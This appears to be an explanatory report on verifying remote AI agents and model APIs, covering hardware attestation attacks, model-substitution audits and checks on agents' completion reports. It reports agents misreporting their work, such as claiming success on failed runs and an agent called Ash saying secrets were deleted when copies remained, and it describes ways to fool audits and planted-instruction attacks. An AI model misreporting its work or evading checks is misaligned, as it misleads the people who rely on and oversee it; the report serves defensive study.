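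The chip makers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, treats them as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The reply is consistent with the companies' technical documents. But Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the data centre for physical security, while many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. A market in which strangers' agents hire one another would be such an application.

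Vendors may still fix a flaw they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access and fell outside the company's threat model. TEE.fail is harder to repair. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix existing processors with a microcode update, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

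### Proving who holds the hardware

Since the attacks need physical access, the obvious defence is to use machines that the counterparty can't touch. But *Proof of Cloud* (2025) observes that standard Intel and AMD attestation reports contain no information about where the machine is, so a server in the operator's garage can produce a report as valid as one from a guarded data centre.

Much of the work since 2025 has tried to fill this gap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post from the first half of 2026 by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, calls the missing evidence "custody", meaning a statement of who controls the hardware and protects it from tampering. The post finds that Amazon and Microsoft signed their attestations, but Google did not sign those from its standard confidential machines, so anyone could boot Google's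 published firmware at home and get a report that looked the same. It also finds that every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already had entry controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

Sakurai proposes a general remedy in which the organisation that manages a machine reads its processor's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it. A verifier performs the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. A report forged on a machine the attacker controls fails this check because the stolen key belongs to a different processor. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. Proof of Cloud ties the report to a separate security chip in the cloud provider's machine, and Sakurai cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for reading that chip. Intel now ships a similar ownership certificate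 with its attestation software, a feature the Ritual author had still been waiting for.

These certificates replace trust in the remote agent's operator with trust in whoever runs the data centre. That is usually an improvement, since a large cloud company has little to gain from one customer file and much business to lose. But a certificate that names the data centre doesn't help if the data centre is the attacker. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious cloud host could read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports without physical access, with a 100% success rate.

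If the remote agent's operator runs the host machine, the operator can forge the evidence, and if the buyer runs it, the buyer can steal the operator's private instructions. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends a neutral host, such as a third company with no stake in the job.

Using several hosts helps a buyer check the result but not keep the data private. According to Ritual, if several operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but a secret is only as safe as the least careful operator who holds it. A buyer could check the address cleaning by sending the file to three hosts, but the file could then leak from any of them.

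### Agents that call a closed model

Many agents consist of a small program on the operator's server and a large model at another company, which the program calls through an API. A TEE on the operator's server can attest the program but not the model, which runs outside it. To attest the model as well, its provider would have to run it in a TEE and pass the evidence on to customers. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes this as typically infeasible for large services.

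Cryptographic proofs cannot yet replace the hardware. They can show that a computation ran correctly without anyone repeating it, but Grigor and colleagues report a time of about 15 seconds for a network of 61,000 parameters, which is roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.

VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) has the more modest goal of proving that the operator passed on what the model provider's servers returned. It doesn't prove what happened inside those servers. Each agent has an Agent Identity Document that lists its model, its tools and how to verify each one. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document, so if the operator declares a different model, the identifier changes.

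For calls to the model, VET uses Web Proofs, which bring a notary into the encrypted connection:

1. The operator's program and the notary open the connection to the model provider together, so that neither can complete it alone.
2. The operator's program sends its request and reads the reply. The notary can read neither.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The operator shows the buyer selected parts of the exchange and hides the rest, such as passwords and private instructions.
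5. The buyer checks the notary's signature, and checks that the request and reply have the form that the identity document specifies.

The provider doesn't have to change anything. A faster option is a TEE proxy, which relays the traffic through an enclave and signs a record of it. But the proxy handles the text unencrypted, so an attack on its hardware would expose everything. Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as market prices. They measured the time per message for both:

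| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

Web Proofs slow down as a conversation grows because each request resends the whole conversation, and the notary's work depends on the length of the text. The size of the model makes little difference. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a trading agent that makes occasional decisions, as in the researchers' demonstration, but they would matter more in a file-cleaning job that calls the model thousands of times.

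The guarantee depends on the notary, because anyone who steals its signing key can forge proofs. Several notaries could share the role to reduce this risk. The guarantee also depends on the model provider, because a Web Proof shows that the provider's server answered a request for a named model, not that it ran that model. VET doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent, so an operator could present an old one again.

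The most troubling limit is that the operator chooses which outputs to show. Suppose a trading agent recommends the operator's own token in 5% of runs. An operator who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and can then publish it with a proof in which every statement is true and discard the other runs. Grigor and colleagues leave this problem to future work and say that VET authenticates an agent's outputs without making the agent independent of its host.

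Using an outside model also defeats the plan for protecting the customer file, because the agent sends the records out of the enclave to the model provider. The buyer then has to worry about whether a second company deletes them.

### An approved build or observed actions

"Attestation" means different things in two systems from November 2026. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks whether an agent is running its approved build, meaning its model, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, which checks what an agent does while it runs and is designed for scientists' shared computing clusters.

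Before the model runs, ATI compares the model's name, the code of a listed tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved values. The researchers tested this in a simulated federation of universities, with up to 75 trials per attack:

| Attack | Stopped without the build check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody replaces the tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
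| Somebody edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Somebody hides instructions in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

The swapped model is the most instructive case because it did the job normally, so its answers and certificate didn't reveal the swap. Only a comparison with the approved build could. The figures for the poisoned tool are weaker evidence than they look, because attacks that no check targeted also rose and fell by 10 to 25 points between runs. The last row shows that checking the build does nothing against planted instructions.

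With all its checks on, ATI stopped 84% of attacks, up from 43%, and completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, partly because they use no special hardware. The report on what an agent is running comes from the agent's own host, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* acknowledges that a compromised host could falsify it. ATI therefore suits an honest operator who wants to know whether somebody has tampered with an agent. It gives little assurance to a buyer who doubts the operator, because the signed report comes from the operator's side.

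In the simulation, ATI also checks builds only when a request enters the federation, so it doesn't check the agents that the request reaches later. When a request passes from one organisation to another, the only entry check is whether the receiving side has revoked the partner, although ATI still applies its permission rules to each tool call. In the file-cleaning job, the buyer could have good evidence about the agent it hired and none about the subcontractor that receives the foreign addresses. According to the paper, a real deployment would attest the receiving agent at every hop. Until one does, a buyer should treat an approved build as evidence about only the first agent.

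AEGIS assumes that attackers will sometimes take over a properly approved agent. Each agent gets a profile of what its task requires: which files it may read, which servers it may contact, which tools it may use and how much data it may send. Software on each machine records the agent's actions at the operating-system level and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the report with the profile and can slow the agent down, suspend it or shut it down. It also compares agents with one another, so it can detect when one leaves data in a shared folder and another sends it out.

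In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected all four of Li and colleagues' attacks in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. By then, between 50 and 519 bytes had left, which is very little of a customer file but enough for a password. Reporting ten times as often cut the delay to a twentieth of a second and raised the verifier's processor use from about 0.04% to 0.44%.

The detection results are weaker evidence about new attacks. When Li and colleagues switched off any one of four specialised rules, only the attack that rule matched got through, so the rules fit these attacks closely. None of the 42 harmless actions triggered a false alarm, which is encouraging, but if the actions were independent, that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action.

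AEGIS gives the cluster's owner a direct check, but its reports would be only a protocol signal to an outside buyer, like the tool traces that AgentTrust reads. Li and colleagues assume an honest operating system and say that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. If a profile omits a restriction on a folder, it permits everything in that folder. Even a complete profile only limits what an agent can access and doesn't test its work.

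## Is the declared model the one that answers?

A company that sells access to a language model claims that requests for model M go to model M. It has an incentive to substitute a model that costs less to run, and the customer sees only text. Many customers buy access through a relay, or gateway, rather than from the model's developer. A relay sells many developers' models through one API (the connection that programs use to send requests) and forwards each request. The agent that cleans the customer file may well use one, in which case a Web Proof would prove only what the relay's server returned.

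A provider can serve a different model without deceiving the user. Anthropic passes some sensitive requests for its Fable 5 model to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to 蕃新聞's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Anthropic notifies the user and the response names the model that ran, so this is less of a problem than an unannounced swap.

### Seventeen shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that resell models such as GPT-5 in regions where the developers don't offer them. These services don't document where the requests go. The researchers searched code published with papers from two 2024 conferences, followed the addresses they found to other projects, and identified 17 services, used in a total of 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

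The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services and put the same questions to the official versions. The worst result was for Gemini-2.5-flash on medical exam questions, where the official model got 83.8% right and the versions on all three services got about 37%. On competition mathematics, one service's Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points below the official version. Another service stayed within 3 points of the official models on average across the mathematics and science tests.

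The researchers tried to identify which models were answering with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Replies from 11 of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Replies from three more matched the advertised model, but unusually loosely. Two services advertised "GPT-5" but returned replies that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

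Zhang, Jiang and colleagues are careful about what each result supports. A gap in accuracy shows that an endpoint is inconsistent with the official one, but not why. They report evidence of substitution only where the fingerprint matches a specific other model. If the service also sells that endpoint under the original name, they call it a deceptive model claim, and they add that this doesn't establish intent. (A reseller may have been cheated by its own supplier.)

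Gemini-2.5-flash showed the largest discrepancy in the study, but its fingerprint was correct on all three services, so the discrepancy is not evidence of substitution. The researchers guess that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money.

The fingerprint results also need some caution. LLMmap did well on six endpoints that the researchers set up themselves, wrongly flagging 3% of honest cases and missing 5% of swaps. But only six of the audit's 11 mismatches pointed to a plainly weaker model or mode. Two pointed to the larger version of a "mini" model, a swap that would normally cost the seller money. The "GPT-5" endpoints that looked like GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, much closer than a model of that size should get. LLMmap may have named the wrong substitute, or the services may have sent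 the mathematics questions to a better model. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that many endpoints differ from the official ones than it is of which models they ran.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also found silent substitutions among ten commercial gateways, along with bills that didn't match the published prices. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. These samples are too small to give a rate for the whole market, but they show that a model's name is a weak signal when it comes from an unknown reseller. Paying more doesn't help either, since Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no relation between a service's price and its loss of accuracy.

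### What an outside customer can test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the main tests against a provider who wants to pass them without serving the declared model. Such a provider can randomly mix answers from the declared model and a substitute, recognise test questions and send only those to the declared model, or withhold data that a test needs. It can also choose a substitute that is hard to detect, such as a quantised copy of the declared model. A quantised copy stores the model's numbers less precisely to reduce running costs.

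| Test | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Answers gave a family name at best, and were right about size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another name usually worked |
| Train a classifier on the model's writing | It told original models from quantised copies about 50% of the time, no better than guessing |
| Run a benchmark | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its quantised copy 77.8%. A provider can also recognise published questions |
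| Compare many outputs with those of a trusted copy | With 20% of the answers swapped for a quantised copy's, the test raised the alarm about as often as it would for an honest provider |
| Turn off randomness and compare the exact text | Honest services never matched a local copy exactly in 100 questions |
| Compare log probabilities, the model's numerical confidence in each word | This gave the strongest signal, but the numbers vary with hardware and software, the customer needs a copy of the model, and the provider can withhold them |

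In April 2025, Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test worked reliably against a determined provider, and they looked to trusted hardware instead. Software tests have since become much better at catching providers that randomly send some requests to a different model.

The older tests struggled partly because honest providers differ from one another. They choose different temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), penalise repeated words or add instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) separates these differences from cheating. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each response would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings shift the whole batch of responses together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that fits the batch best. It then counts the responses that still lie more than three standard deviations out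 and compares that count with the counts from a range of honest set-ups.

With 200 requests and short answers, the method caught these shares of cheating providers:

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% of answers swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | The previous release, Qwen3.6-27B | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-31B | A cheaper sibling, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
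| Qwen3.8-27B | Another family, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% |

Two older tests of output distributions caught none of the 10% cases for the first two pairs. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But when the substitute was the previous Qwen release served from the developer's own platform, and the auditor used ordinary customer settings, API-TAIL caught none of the 10% cases and only 7% of the 25% cases. It also needs the model's weights, so it can't audit closed models such as GPT-6.

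For closed models, Fang and colleagues ask about obscure numerical facts at the edge of what the claimed model can recall. The claimed model tends to repeat the same answer to these questions, sometimes a wrong one, and other models tend not to. The test caught all 155 full substitutions it was tried on and flagged none of 16 honest endpoints, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. The questions are harder to recognise than a public benchmark because they look like ordinary requests and the auditor can keep generating new ones, but Fang and colleagues don't claim the test is secure against a provider that recognises every question. Cai and colleagues' verdict therefore still holds in its strict form, though it is now cheap to catch a provider who cheats carelessly.

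### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

A cooperative provider can make its text easier to check. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for services that show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor draws up a secret list of tokens (words or fragments of words) for each model, covering about 30% of its vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries. Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary. If a different model wrote it, the count will differ from what the claimed model normally produces.

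The researchers tested this on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, setting the alarm to go off for 1% of honest summaries. On average, it caught 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, and 87.4% for the hardest pair of models. Heavily rewriting the summaries lowered the average on mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate marked summaries passed as genuine 62.9% of the time.

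A more basic limit is that the mark is in the summary, not in the answer the customer relies on. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model and use the declared one only for the summary, and every check would pass. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that vouching for the answer needs further evidence. The method also works only if the provider joins the scheme, which a shadow API has little reason to do.

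### IMMACULATE: proof on request

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, also need the provider's cooperation, but their check covers the answer itself and the number of tokens on the bill. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model. This is a hash that fixes the model without revealing it.
2. For each request, the server runs its usual, faster version of the model and saves the scores that this version gave to the possible next tokens. It returns the answer, the token count and a hash of the saved scores.
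3. An auditor posing as a customer sends requests. When an answer arrives, the auditor reveals itself and asks for a proof.
4. The provider reruns the request with the committed model, using a form of computation that outsiders can verify, and compares the new scores with the saved ones.
5. The auditor checks the proof and learns how far apart the scores were, without seeing the model.

The comparison has to allow for honest differences. Rounding on graphics processors varies from run to run, and a tiny difference can change one word, after which two copies of the same model may write entirely different texts. Guo and colleagues avoid this by making the committed model follow the words the server has already produced. At each word, they measure how much the committed model's scores differ from the server's. Rounding produces small gaps nearly everywhere, while a different model produces many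 large ones. The pattern of these gaps is called the "logit distance distribution".

In formal terms, let *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* be the served model's logits (its raw scores for the possible tokens) at step *i*, and *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*\* those of the committed model after the same earlier choices. The logit distance distribution is the distribution of Dis(*ℓ<sub>i</sub>*, *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*\*) over the steps, where Dis is a measure of distance. Guo and colleagues mainly use total variation. If the two sets of logits correspond to probabilities *p<sub>v</sub>* and *q<sub>v</sub>* for each token *v*, then

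TV = ½ Σ<sub>v</sub> |*p<sub>v</sub>* − *q<sub>v</sub>*|,

which is 0 when the two models agree completely and 1 when they share no likely token. The auditor flags a response if the share of steps with TV above a threshold *t*<sub>1</sub> is greater than a second threshold *t*<sub>2</sub>.

For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest service, compared with 1.7% for a quantised copy and 11% when the researchers substituted the 8B model. These cases are easy to tell apart over many responses, but a single response is harder to judge because the thresholds must rarely flag honest providers. Extrapolating from a few thousand requests, the researchers estimated a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. At those thresholds, they detected a smaller model in 42% to 99% of individual responses, but a quantised copy in only 1.3% to 10.3%.

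Saving and hashing the scores slows the service by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is practical only because very few requests need one.

IMMACULATE has low overhead but two weaknesses. The commitment ties the provider to one model, but it doesn't prove that this is the model the provider claims to run. Anyone can check the commitment for an open model by computing the model's hash, but the developer of a closed model could commit to a weaker one from the start. The prototype also produces its proofs in an Intel TEE, so a provider who owns the machine could try the physical attacks described earlier.

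### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a provider cheats on a share *α* of requests, and a check has a detection rate *d* when there is cheating to find. A random audit then catches the provider with probability *αd* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *αd*. If the audits are independent, the chance that *N* of them all find nothing is (1 − *αd*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The auditor wants this to be no more than *η*, the accepted chance of missing the cheating:

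(1 − *αd*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≤ *η*

*N* ln(1 − *αd*) ≤ ln *η*

*N* ≥ ln *η* / ln(1 − *αd*)

The inequality turns round in the last line because ln(1 − *αd*) is negative. The smallest sufficient number of audits is therefore *N* = ln *η* / ln(1 − *αd*), rounded up. With *α* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.05, a perfect check needs 29 audits. A check that catches only 1% of cheating needs about 3,000, which is the example Guo and colleagues give. The table shows *N* for the same 5% chance of missing the cheating:

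| Share of requests cheated on | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.42 | *d* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 70 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 | 712 | 29,956 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,132 | 299,572 |

The formula does not include the provider's total traffic, so three thousand audits are as informative about a service with a billion requests as about one with a million. This is why even very slow proofs add so little to a large provider's costs.

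When *αd* is small, *N* is roughly ln(1/*η*) / (*αd*), so halving the cheating rate *α* doubles the number of audits needed. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) derive the same rule in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* for tests that use only the returned text. Their version holds when the substitute sometimes gives answers that the real model would almost never give. If the two models' answers overlap too much for that, the number of requests needed grows with 1/*α*², so halving *α* quadruples it.

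Under the formula, any alarm also counts as proof of cheating. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and 3,000 audits a day, an honest provider would set off at least one alarm on about 3% of days. Guo and colleagues therefore accept up to three alarms a day, which makes false accusations extremely rare but slows detection. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of those, the auditor sees a fourth alarm on only about 35% of days and needs roughly a week to have a 95% chance of catching the provider.

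All of this assumes the provider can't tell an audit from an ordinary request. Any audits it recognises are wasted, as with probes of an Agent Card, so a provider that spots nine in ten raises the number needed about tenfold. An IMMACULATE auditor reveals itself each time it asks for a proof, so it would presumably need a steady supply of fresh accounts. The audits also have to be spread over time like real traffic, because a provider that swaps models only at busy hours will pass any number of tests sent at night.

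### One request that matters

Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because swapping the model saves very little per request and so is profitable only in volume. That assumption is sensible for a provider trying to cut its computing bill, but it fails when a single answer is worth a lot to somebody.

Suppose a buyer's agent makes 10,000 calls to a model, and one of them decides whether to approve a $2 million payment. The provider, or an employee who has taken a bribe, serves the declared model 9,999 times and swaps it for that one call. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a scheme that proves random samples of a model's computation, gives the formula for sampling from a fixed batch. If *b* of *M* items are bad and the auditor checks *s* of them, the chance of missing every bad one is

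C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a single bad item this comes to 1 − *s*/*M*. An auditor who checks 100 of the 10,000 calls will miss the swap 99% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it would take 9,500 checks, even if every check were perfect.

Those figures assume that the auditor samples the buyer's own calls. IMMACULATE's auditor sends separate requests, none of which is the payment decision, so a provider that cheats only on the payment decision would pass every audit.

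The buyer would do better to pick out the payment call and check it directly. IMMACULATE lets a user request a proof for a particular answer, provided the user asks before the provider deletes the saved scores. This check would probably expose a much smaller model but would usually miss a quantised copy. The buyer should also check the invoice, because even the declared model can approve a bad payment.

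## Reports of finished work and the actual state of the system

An agent can run the declared model on approved software and still do a job badly, then report that it went well. A completion report is an agent's statement that it has finished a task, such as "completed" in A2A or "your refund has been processed" in a chat. Evidence of completion is something that would look different if the agent had not done the work, such as the cleaned file or the entry in a bank's database. An agent's log of its own actions falls between the two, because it can show that the agent sent a command but not always what the command achieved.

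### How often the report is wrong

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the closing messages of customer-service agents with the databases they had worked on. The agents were tested on τ²-bench, which simulates customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. The agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs, 47% of the failed shop runs and 3% of the failed telephone runs. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents worked with apps for email, payments and shopping. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they recorded any result.

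Those percentages are shares of failures, but a buyer who receives a "completed" message needs to know what share of such messages are false. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, Advani's counts imply that about 11% of the claims were false for the airline, 12% for the shop and 0.4% for the telephone company. Advani thinks the telephone figure may be low because customers could operate their own devices and see whether a repair had worked. But only the telephone setting worked this way, so something else about its tasks could be responsible.

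Asking another language model to read the conversation helps very little. Advani tried five models as judges and measured how well they told false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because they tended to take confident closing language as a sign of success. A simple classifier that counts words and phrases scored 0.83. But it has to learn from past runs with known outcomes, which a buyer dealing with a stranger won't have.

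Agents can also underreport their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) told agents on τ²-bench to end every message with a tag for the current stage of the task. GPT-6 Astra named the right stage every time midway through a task, but only 48% of the time once the task was complete. Its wrong tags after completion all named an earlier stage. (These figures disregard extra formatting that violated the instructions.) A client that waits for "completed" before checking anything could therefore fail to notice that a job is finished. By contrast, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right 87% to 89% of the time after completion and at most 12% of the time midway.

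### Deleted secrets that were still there

The closest match to the deletion of the customer file is in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents running on OpenClaw, two using Claude Opus 4.6 and four using Kimi K2.5. Each agent had its own virtual machine, permanent storage and an email account, and could run commands and talk to people and other agents on Discord. *Agents of Chaos* describes eleven cases of failure, including impersonated owners and endless loops.

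In one case, a researcher emailed an invented password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and asked it to keep the password secret. The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but under further pressure it reset its local mail program and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. The reset had also cut Ash off from its email, so the owner had to set up its email again.

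In another case, Ash had named six researchers in a public post, and one of them demanded that it delete what it knew about them. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said that "the record is gone", but the names were still in the conversation it was having at the time. A second researcher noticed because Ash had acknowledged knowing the first one in a separate private chat.

In both cases the deletion missed a copy, just as the file-cleaning agent might miss a log or backup. People caught the errors because they could check the system another way, which the buyer of a $40 job cannot do.

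A report can also be true but omit something important. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background scripts and announced "Setup Complete!" Both scripts were running, but neither had any instruction to stop. Checking only that the requested monitoring was running would not have revealed this.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and one example of each was enough. They don't estimate how often the failures happen, and the eleven cases in two weeks don't show how common they are in ordinary use, because the participants were looking for problems.

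### Ten "PASS" claims

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, tried to count false reports on AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents share solutions to problems. A coordinating agent announces repairs to the platform's software and marks them "PASS". In 179 announcements from August to October 2026, they found ten separate claims about code changes and searched for the code described in each one.

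Lei and Lei found the reported work in the named file for 6 of the 10 claims and somewhere in the folders they searched for 8. Eight announcements gave both a file name and a recognisable feature to look for, and four of these failed the search of the named file. Lei and Lei conclude that a "PASS" needs independent verification.

That is sensible advice, but the study gives it little support. Ten claims are very few, and the 95% confidence interval around 6 in 10 runs from 26% to 88%. Lei and Lei also operate the coordinating agent and did all the checking themselves. More importantly, their own breakdown finds the promised code somewhere in all four failed cases:

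- In two cases, the code was in a different file from the one the announcement named. Either the agent changed the wrong file or it wrote down the wrong name.
- In one case, the code was in a file with the right name, in a folder outside the search.
- In one case, the code was inside the search area, in a file with the right name. Lei and Lei can't say which rule made the claim fail, and they list the verdict as "not reproducible".

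So the study does not show that any repair was missing or, because it ran none of the code, that any repair worked. Three claims failed another test, which required the file to have changed at or after the time of the announcement. However, an agent that repaired a file before announcing the repair would also fail that test.

A wrong file name still does some harm, because anyone who follows the announcement will look in the wrong place. But two of the four failures seem to come from the search rather than the agent, which suggests that a check can also be wrong.

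### Looking at the result

A checker can avoid relying on an agent's account by examining what the agent left behind. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, distinguish "record" evidence, which comes from the log of the agent's commands, from "world" evidence, which comes from the delivered files. Their system gives a language model six separate roles and works as follows:

1. One role lists the claims the agent made, before any check has taken place.
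2. Another writes down the conditions that the finished work must meet. It sees the task and a description of the starting state but not the agent's account, so the agent can't narrow the goal to what it managed to do.
3. A critic attacks the conditions.
4. Three more roles propose a test for each condition, run it and review the result.
5. An ordinary program, not a model, combines the results into a verdict.

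The conditions φ<sub>1</sub>, …, φ<sub>n</sub> should together imply the claim *c*. The critic looks for cases where the conditions are too weak, meaning every φ<sub>i</sub> holds but *c* is false, or too strict, meaning *c* is true but some φ<sub>i</sub> fails. For the customer file, "no duplicates remain" is too weak on its own because an empty file would pass. Requiring the rows to be in their original order is too strict if the buyer never asked for that.

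The program that gives the verdict doesn't treat a log entry as conclusive evidence about the delivered files. If the log is the only support for the final result, the verdict is "unverified". A test that crashes or times out never counts as a pass.

Sun and colleagues attached the verifier to a working agent, which received any counterexamples and could fix its mistakes before finishing:

| Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier |
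|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 12 mathematics problems | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 87 command-line tasks | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, 50 tasks on software flaws | 37 | 45 |

The gains are substantial, but the verifier made each task take about ten times as long. The researchers ran each task only once per condition and did not test the agent alone with the same extra time. On Terminal-Bench, the agent with the verifier solved 16 tasks that the agent alone did not, but failed 6 that the agent alone solved.

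They also used the verifier to choose the best of five recorded runs. On the 36 tasks where some runs had passed and others had failed, it ranked a passing run first 30 times. The same model, scoring only the text of the runs, did so 24 times. This comparison probably overstates the verifier's advantage, because a tie for first place between a passing run and a failing one counted as a success. A method with only a handful of possible verdicts should produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores.

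Two of its six misses came from checking the agent's work against something the agent had produced. In one, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and the verifier compared the answer with the agent's own repaired copy. The buyer of the cleaned file could make the same mistake by checking addresses against a reference list that the remote agent supplied.

A much cheaper arrangement gets part of the benefit. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of organising checks for seven coding models, using about thirty tasks from Terminal-Bench and a similar number from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best designs used a separate critic, a cheap model that started with no memory of the work, could run its own tests and could not change the files.

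| Who checks, and when | Change on Terminal-Bench | Change on SWE-bench | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, told at the start to check its work | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 points | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| The agent, reminded as it works | +3.5 to +5.4 points | −0.3 to +3.6 points | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| The agent, asked again when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 points | −0.5 to +6.2 points | Up to 1.76 times |
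| A separate critic, before acceptance | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

An agent that tests its own work tends to test the cases it already had in mind. In one task, an agent had to write a search pattern that would find dates in a log. It tested its pattern and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line with the date before the network address. The pattern missed that date, and the agent fixed the pattern.

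Giving the critic the agent's full log as well as its changes raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the coding tasks but did not consistently improve results. Adding critics helped a little. On Terminal-Bench, four critics raised the success rate from 62.7% to 65.8% and the total cost by a third.

These figures measure final success after the agent has made repairs, not the critic's detection rate. The critic also worked inside the agent's workspace, with an agent that would act on its findings. A buyer using A2A sees only the returned file. That is enough to check the cleaning, but the remote agent might refuse to make corrections or might charge for them.

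### When the check is wrong

A direct check is a piece of software or a judgement, and it can also be faulty. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined 82 official evaluators from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark in which a separate program grades each task. It found that 27 of them accepted wrong work or rejected correct work.

A language model read the evaluators' code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 survived. The researchers then built and ran test cases for 70 defects and confirmed 36 across the 27 evaluators. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks on the researchers' machines. Including the surviving defects that no test confirmed would raise the total to 62 evaluators, but 27 is the safer number.

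Most of the surviving defects made the evaluator too lenient. One evaluator graded a job that moved transaction records into a new database. It compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". A buyer who only counts the rows and remaining duplicates in a cleaned file would miss the same kind of error.

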